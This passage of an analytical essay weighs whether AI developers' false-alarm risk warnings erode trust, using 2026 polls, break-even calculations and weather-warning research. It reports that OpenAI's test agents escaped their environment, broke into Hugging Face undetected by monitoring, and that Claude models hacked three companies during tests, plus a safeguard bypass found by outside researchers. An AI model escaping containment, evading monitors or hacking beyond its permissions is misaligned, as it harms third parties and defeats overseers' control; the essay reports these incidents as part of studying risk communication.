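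Outsiders also had a reason to doubt the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Someone who saw the June order as punishment could disbelieve the official explanation even without a history of false alarms. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so it wasn't singling out Anthropic.

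### Hugging Face and Astra

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gioino (2026) recounts in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests.

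These break-ins confirmed the warning that advanced models could hack real targets, which should make the public more likely to believe the next warning. They also showed that the developers had failed to contain their own systems, which gives people less reason to rely on a developer's assurance that a model is safe. In the British experiment with extreme-weather forecasts, people who had seen many misses trusted the forecasts less and offered more for protection. The public may have reacted to the summer of 2026 in the same way.

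OpenAI then issued its own most serious warning, saying on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level. Two days later the company began a limited release, giving only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

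OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite classification, which others could prove wrong. Sceptics could also ask why a company would start selling a model within two days of calling it critically dangerous. OpenAI says the safeguards make the public version acceptable. Customers have to take much of that on trust, since they can't see what the unrestricted model would do.

### Wrong before, or selling something?

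People can disbelieve a warning because earlier ones proved wrong or because whoever gives it stands to profit. Only the first is a cry-wolf effect. A commercial motive is just as good a reason to doubt a company that has never given a warning before, although repeated false alarms can make the motive seem more plausible.

In September, a columnist in Mint argued that stories about rogue agents and human extinction advertise the power of AI just as AI companies are preparing trillion-dollar share offerings. He compared this with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which he thought had made Facebook look like an unbeatable place to advertise. His argument was based entirely on the companies' motives, and he mentioned no earlier warning that had failed. He ended by accepting that AI agents might soon be able to do unprecedented harm.

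AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a political version of this argument. The campaign group says that talk of extinction drew European officials' attention away from proven harms and towards voluntary rules that suited the industry. That would be a reason to distrust the companies even if their warnings were accurate.

Jones (2026) makes the most explicit cry-wolf charge in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug. He writes that technology executives have warned for years of mass unemployment and imminent catastrophe, and that none of it has happened. He also cites Bill Gates's prediction that spam would soon disappear and Elon Musk's that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. He suspects that the companies want to sell shares and burden their rivals with regulation. But he thinks the risk of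 AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure is serious, and worries that exaggeration will obscure it.

Jones's list is weaker than it looks. Gates and Musk were making promises, and a broken promise about spam is little evidence of whether a warning of danger is honest. Other items are too recent to have been proved wrong. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had said only weeks earlier that there was about a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. If that hasn't happened by 2036, it will be only slight evidence against him, because he already thought survival was much more likely.

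Tests of the new model are the relevant evidence for sceptics who doubt developers because of GPT-2, but for those who suspect a sales pitch, it matters more whether the companies ever act on the danger when doing so costs them money. OpenAI did pause training twice in three months, according to Gioino. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Altman also ruled out a 2026 share offering on safety grounds. That decision is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI was frightening people to sell shares that year, though the warnings could still help a later offering.

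The Mint column treats even a company's admission of failure as advertising, which leaves little room for such evidence. It credits the AI companies with first revealing the risks of their products, but Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued in March that portraying AI as dangerous helps companies raise money but puts off consumers, and cited an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

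Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. He insisted that his warning wasn't marketing, but some commentators were unconvinced, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*.

### What people told pollsters

The best evidence on whether people believed the warnings is a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Some of the other 74% may have had no opinion, so they can't all be counted as thinking the leaders were sincere. On a separate question in the same poll, 22% said they didn't know whether AI development should pause, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

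Other pollsters asked about trust in the companies or fear of AI, but not about the warnings. The table draws on CBS News (2026), Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the two reports on the Politico poll. The questions are paraphrased unless they are in quotation marks.

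| Poll | Date in 2026 and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 13–15 May, US adults | Are AI companies trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power"? | 78% yes |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Verasight | Published 13 July, 1,690 adults | Whom are industry-drafted rules mainly designed to help? | 43% the companies, 9% the public |
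| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| Public First for Politico | Same | Are AI leaders' extinction warnings a marketing stunt? | 26% yes |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Do you worry that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% yes |

Most people, then, thought the danger was real and the companies self-interested. These views are compatible, since a person can believe a chemical company's warning that its plant might explode and still not want the company to write the safety rules. In the CBS poll, 71% also said that AI companies were trying to advance science and medicine, which means many respondents thought the companies had both good and selfish aims.

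The 27% figure from June counts people who thought extinction likely, while the 63% figure from September includes people who saw only a moderate risk, so the rise doesn't show that fear of extinction more than doubled. Public First began asking questions the day after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and within days of Coxon's resignation. A poll in a quieter week might have found less concern.

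Belief in the danger was also a poor predictor of support for precautions. Jain found that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested arguments for AI regulation and found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Citing past warnings as a reason to worry did not make catastrophe seem plausible to them. If support depends so little on belief in the warnings, developers could lose a lot of credibility without losing much public support for safety rules.

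Respondents could express that support without giving anything up, however. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 1,007 likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The survey paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which makes the result more convincing. But nobody had to lose a day's wages, as a family evacuating for a hurricane might, or wait months to run an experiment.

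The few figures that track opinion over time show no sign that people stopped paying attention to warnings about AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. If that warning had made people dismiss later ones, concern probably would not have returned to almost the same level. But Gallup asked about harm in general, and people may have been thinking of their jobs.

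### What governments did

Judging by its actions, the Trump administration believed some of the warnings in June. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, and his officials took Fable 5 off the market ten days later. On 26 June they let Mythos 5 return, but only for a group of just over 100 American companies and agencies.

In September, by contrast, the president called fears about AI a hoax, according to Interia, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). The Blaze reports that he rejected a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence, giving as his reason that he wanted the United States to lead the AI race. He may have disbelieved the warnings, but there is no sign that GPT-2 or any other false alarm influenced him.

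Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) described it in the president's words as self-policing. Officials would have had little reason to ask for auditors if they thought the danger was imaginary, but a government that wanted to calm the public with little effort might also have chosen an unenforceable promise.

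Other politicians wanted binding rules, including Senator Chris Van Hollen, who called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Congress was unlikely to act soon because the House was in recess until November, but the states had moved faster. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced models, and the Illinois requirement to protect model weights both take effect on 1 January 2027. Only 16% of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to stop states from making such laws.

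These decisions don't necessarily show whether officials believed the warnings. An official can restrict a model because voters are worried, or leave it unrestricted because a donor objects, without having a view on whether the developer is right.

### Would outside testers be more credible?

Independent testing can address both kinds of doubt. Testers can check a model directly, so nobody has to rely on the developer's record, and they have no financial stake in the model. In Verasight's poll, 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. A smaller majority, 59%, favoured an existing federal programme when the AI Policy Institute described it as having government experts test for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

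Outside testers still depend on what the company gives them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that companies often run models internally with safeguards off, so published tests may not represent how the companies use the models. That is what happened at Hugging Face, and a tester who examined only the public version would have missed the danger. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This should help if the evaluators can see internal versions and publish findings that the company dislikes.

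Testers can raise false alarms too. Amazon's researchers were outsiders, and their report on Fable led to a suspension that was probably unnecessary. The bypass they found was real, but the government had no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such findings on four questions:

- How much does the bypass add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
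- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

According to Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure. A company that has just lost 18 days of sales benefits from a scale that makes such findings look minor, so outsiders should help to set it. But a scale is necessary, because without one the government can only ignore a report or shut down the model.

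### Why 2026 can't isolate a cry-wolf effect

To measure a cry-wolf effect, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same warning after different histories of false alarms. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 and Anthropic's 2026 warning about Mythos don't allow that comparison, because GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs, while Mythos could complete a government-designed simulated attack. If people believed Anthropic more readily than they had believed OpenAI, the stronger evidence may fully explain the difference.

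The summer's break-ins also make a cry-wolf effect harder to detect. If, to use invented figures, earlier false alarms had lowered the share of people who believed developers by ten points and the attack on Hugging Face had raised it by twenty, pollsters would have seen a rise of ten points and might have concluded that false alarms do no harm. Politics could also have hidden an effect. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters, and the president's own statements may have widened that gap.

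The polls also surveyed the wrong people for detecting any lasting damage from the GPT-2 episode. The researchers who mocked OpenAI in 2019 were specialists, and most of the public has probably never heard of GPT-2. Any damage would show among engineers, technology journalists and officials, and a national sample includes few of them. None of the polls asked whether companies should guard their model weights more closely.

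A pollster could learn more by asking people who doubt a warning whether they doubt it because developers have been wrong before or because developers have something to sell. Asking the same people these questions before and after a precaution that looks needless would help even more. The AI Policy Institute happened to finish its survey on 11 June, the day before the government suspended Fable 5, so it could have measured the effect of the suspension by surveying the same voters again in July.

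## How much should possible lost credibility count against a precaution?

Nobody has measured how much support an AI developer loses when a precaution proves needless. But a company can work out how large the loss would have to be to change its decision. In the example below, a fairly cheap precaution against a 10% chance of danger is worth taking unless one false alarm would reduce later protection by more than about 18%. The laboratory experiments suggest that each false alarm has a much smaller effect, perhaps 3%. That margin disappears, though, if later AI models will be far more dangerous than the present one.

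### A break-even calculation

The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that this AI model is dangerous
- *L*, the loss the precaution would avert if it is
- *c*, the cost of the precaution
- *d*, the fraction of later protection lost after a false alarm
- *q*, the chance that a later model is dangerous
- *M*, the loss that full support for protection would avert then

On average, the precaution averts a loss of *pL*. The company pays *c* whatever happens. With probability 1 − *p* the precaution proves to be a false alarm, and the company then loses a fraction *d* of later protection that is worth *qM*. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

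*pL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*dqM*

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* and *M* are both 100, *c* is 2 and *q* is 0.5. The expected benefit is 10. If a false alarm destroys 5% of later protection (*d* = 0.05), the expected loss from reduced credibility is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.25. Adding *c* brings the total to 4.25, which is less than half the expected benefit. The precaution would only break even if *d* were 8/45, or about 0.18.

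This also applies when support doesn't shrink gradually. Executives usually either approve a lockdown or refuse it, so a *d* of 0.05 can also mean a 5% chance that they refuse the next one. In that case, the company should skip the first lockdown only if a false alarm would create more than an 18% chance that the executives refuse a later one they would otherwise have approved.

All these values are invented, and nobody has measured any of them for AI. The next table shows how the break-even *d* changes with the chance of danger and the cost of the precaution.

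| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cost of 1 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0% | Never worth taking |
| 5% | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 48% | 45% | 38% |

With a cost of 2, lost credibility can change the decision only when the chance of danger is between 2% and about 35%. If false alarms didn't reduce credibility, the company should take the precaution whenever the chance is above 2%. A *d* of 5% raises that threshold to 4.4%, and a *d* of 10% raises it to 6.7%. If a false alarm would end all later support, the threshold is about 35%.

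### If the next model is worse

The example assumes that a later dangerous model would do no more harm than this one. Many people who worry about AI expect later models to do much more. If *M* is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected harm from lost credibility rises from 2.25 to 22.5, and the precaution is no longer worth taking. The break-even *d* falls to 1.8%, which is less than the effect of one false alarm in the laboratory. Someone who thinks the main danger is a few years away therefore has a serious reason to save credibility for it.

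But practice also becomes more valuable when later models are more dangerous. Anthropic activated its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 partly to learn how to run them. If a lockdown makes later protection 2% more effective, that gain cancels a 2% loss of support, however large *M* is. Nobody has measured the value of practice either, so we can't tell from a large *M* alone whether the company should wait.

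The damage from false alarms can also accumulate. If each one destroys 5% of the remaining support, five in a row leave 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the original. Suppose a company locks down five models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, before a sixth with a 50% chance. Even allowing for the shrinking support, the five lockdowns avert about 45 in expected losses. If all five prove needless, the company loses 10 directly and about 11 through weaker protection for the sixth model, but the policy was still sensible because its expected benefit was larger than those losses.

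This assumes that every false alarm reduces support by the same percentage. People might instead forgive the first and lose patience after the third. If five successive alarms cut the remaining support by 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, only 44% of the original support would remain. But support might recover between alarms, especially if several years pass or new people take over.

The person who decides may also fear being blamed for a false alarm, which the formula leaves out. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. A security chief with this fear might reject a precaution that is good for the company, even if the company's credibility would hardly suffer.

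### What a miss would do

A company that skips a precaution to protect its credibility risks a miss. The formula includes the direct harm of that miss but not its effect on later support for protection. Misses reduce trust in the source, but they can also increase that support, as they did in the British experiment with extreme-weather forecasts. So *d* should measure lost protection, and a company that measures only its own reputation could get the wrong answer.

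The case for the precaution is a little weaker if a miss would increase later protection. Suppose protection would otherwise be incomplete, and a theft would prompt improvements worth 30% of *M*. In the original example, those improvements are worth 15 on average, because a later dangerous model has only a 50% chance of appearing. The loss from the theft itself is 100, so the possible improvements don't justify leaving a dangerous model unguarded.

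### How sure should a forecaster be?

Roulston and Smith (2004) studied the same problem for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, which begins with the question of whether we are too hard on the shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering his call costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a true alarm costs $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his calls could be false.

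That rule assumes that the villagers always come. Roulston and Smith instead let the share of people who act on a warning depend on how sure the forecaster has to be before issuing it:

share who act = (warning threshold)^λ

The exponent λ measures intolerance of false alarms. Everyone acts on every warning when λ is zero, but as it rises, people increasingly ignore a forecaster who warns at low probabilities.

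Suppose acting costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, and λ is 0.2. If the forecaster warns at a 1% chance of harm, about 40% of people act. If she waits for a 30% chance, about 79% do. She then gives no warning of some harmful events, but because more people respond to her other warnings, total losses fall by about half. This was roughly the largest gain Roulston and Smith found, and it arose when high-probability forecasts were almost as common as low-probability ones.

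For rare events and audiences very intolerant of false alarms, raising the warning threshold reduced losses by less than 5%. Such people act only when a warning is nearly certain to be right, and forecasters are rarely that sure of a rare event. This counts against an AI developer withholding warnings to win over its harshest critics, because it would give up many useful warnings and still persuade few of those critics.

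Even a λ of 0.2 assumes a strong reaction. In the example where the best threshold is 30%, lowering it to 1% raises the false alarm ratio only from 35% to about 50%, yet halves the number of people who act. In the British experiment, raising the ratio from 25% to 58% reduced what people offered for protection by only 8%. The benefit of holding back warnings is therefore probably much smaller than the largest estimates. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the true relationship is poorly understood, and recommend that forecasters give probabilities and let users choose their own thresholds.

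### Trust where floods are rare

In Roulston and Smith's calculation, people respond to the forecaster's general policy. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated a town whose trust rises and falls with each flood warning. The town's preparedness is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for its memory of past floods and one for its trust in the warning system. Floods refresh the memory, which then fades by half every 25 years. In the basic version, each correct warning raises trust by 0.1, and each false alarm or missed flood lowers it by the same amount.

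One false alarm therefore lowers preparedness by 0.05. Under Sawada and colleagues' damage equation, the next correctly predicted flood then does about 8% more damage. A missed flood that does half the maximum damage raises memory by up to 0.5 but lowers trust by 0.1, so preparedness rises by up to 0.2. The memory fades afterwards, but the lost trust returns only after a correct warning.

The simulation shows why false alarms can do harm even when precautions are free. When Sawada and colleagues left trust out and made precautions free, the best policy was to warn at the slightest chance of a flood. With trust included, that policy did badly because people were poorly prepared when a flood came. The researchers call this an "implicit cost" of false alarms, and it corresponds to the last term in the break-even formula.

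Trust made the most difference in towns with high levees. Few people there have seen a flood, so residents' preparedness depends much more on whether they believe the forecasters than it does where floods are common. In flood-prone places, people remember past floods, and forecasters have many chances to regain trust.

Like Sawada and colleagues' study, Roulston and Smith's suggests that distrust is most harmful when events are rare. They found that warnings lose more of their value to an intolerant audience when events are rarer. They also found that forecasters gain little by raising the warning threshold for rare events, whereas Sawada and colleagues are more optimistic that choosing the right threshold can reduce the harm.

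Model security resembles the situation of the town behind high levees. Few people remember a damaging theft of model weights, so support for protection depends heavily on trust in those who warn of one. Developers may find it harder than flood forecasters to regain that trust, because a flood still arrives after a correct warning, while a developer who deters a thief may get no credit.

However, Sawada and colleagues assumed the amounts by which trust changes in the simulation rather than estimating them from a real town. Trust also falls by the same amount whether the forecaster put the chance of a flood at 45% or 95%. Real people might forgive the 45% forecast more easily.

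### Doubt without a history

People can have good reason to disregard a warning even if they have never experienced a false alarm. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, analysed a game between an authority that receives a signal of danger and an evacuee who sees only whether the authority orders people to leave. A rational evacuee leaves if the chance of a real threat, given the order, is high enough to justify the burden of leaving. The authority weighs the burden that an evacuation places on itself, which may be different. If that burden is small, the authority may give orders that the evacuee would be sensible to ignore.

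Even a fairly accurate signal can give mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare, as with OpenAI's detector for machine-written text. Rigos and colleagues conclude that better detection could prevent much of the waste caused by the cry-wolf effect. They also favour announcing drills in advance so that people don't mistake them for emergencies.

An AI company's security team is in a similar position to the authority, since a lockdown delays the research staff more than the security team. Executives who know this may discount the team's first request as much as its fifth. If so, skipping a needless lockdown would not make them more willing to approve the next one. Better tests would help more, and so would sharing the burden of the delay between the two departments.

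### What do failed warnings prove?

So far the calculation has counted lost support against a precaution whether or not the audience is right to withdraw it. Sometimes the audience is right to do so. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* is a reply to people who infer too much from warnings that did not come true.

He imagines a doctor whose patient is taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each time, the doctor had said only that the next dose might be fatal, without claiming to know which one would be.

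Alexander thinks critics of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, made the patient's mistake. They argued that safety advocates had worried about earlier, smaller models that proved harmless, so there was no reason to listen to them about larger ones. He replies that AI will almost certainly become dangerous at some level of ability, but nobody knows which, so it is reasonable to test each new model even if the first several tests find nothing.

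A simple calculation supports him. Suppose there are five doses, each with an 18% chance of being the first fatal one, and a 10% chance that none is fatal. After four harmless doses, either the fifth is fatal or none is, so the chance that the fifth kills is 18/28, or 64%. The four false alarms have made the next warning much more urgent. They have also raised the chance that the drug is harmless at every dose from 10% to 36%, which gives the patient's scepticism some support.

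The example depends on a danger that grows with each step, and Alexander accepts that many dangers don't grow this way. He invents Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will establish a dictatorship if they win. The danger doesn't grow from one election to the next, so her repeated failed predictions should count against her.

Even when the danger does grow, a long record of wrong warnings is evidence of poor judgement. The patient should still fear 1,000 mg, because any drug becomes toxic at some dose, but the doctor's record is a reason to doubt that he knows which dose is fatal. Similarly, a developer's failed warnings can discredit its claims to special knowledge without showing that advanced AI is safe. People who doubt that AI must eventually become dangerous will not accept Alexander's starting point, and failed warnings should make them think the danger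 even less likely.

The more confident a source's warnings were, the faster it should lose trust when they turn out to be false alarms. Suppose an executive initially sees a 50% chance that a security team's stated probabilities are accurate and a 50% chance that the true danger behind each warning is only 1%. The table shows how much confidence the executive should still have in the team's probabilities after a run of false alarms.

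| False alarms in a row | Each warning gave a 5% chance | Each warning gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 34% |
| 3 | 47% | 11% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 11% | Almost 0% |

If acting costs 2% of the loss it would avert, as in the break-even example, and the executive ignores any effect on later support, the precaution remains worth taking until 27 consecutive 5% warnings, or six consecutive 50% warnings, have proved false. Alexander is therefore right about the first team for much longer than about the second, where his critics are soon right. These figures treat each warning as separate evidence, but if ten warnings all came from the same faulty test, the executive would have learned mainly that the test was bad.

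An accurate probability can still be too low to act on. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers stop listening after two false alarms, and a wolf eats them all. With their lives at stake, they should have kept responding. But Roulston and Smith's villagers stood to lose only $600 worth of sheep, so a 5% chance of a wolf meant an average loss of $30, while answering the call cost $60. They could believe the boy and still reasonably ignore him. A commenter on the parable compares a boy who shouts at every 5% chance to an oversensitive car alarm.

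AI developers have mostly given no probabilities, so people can read the same record very differently. A sceptic might count GPT-2, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent as three false alarms, although the evidence on the last two is unsettled. If the sceptic takes each as a claim of a 50% chance of danger, their confidence in the developers should fall from 50% to 11%. A defender who takes each as a claim of a 5% chance should lower theirs only from 50% to 47%.
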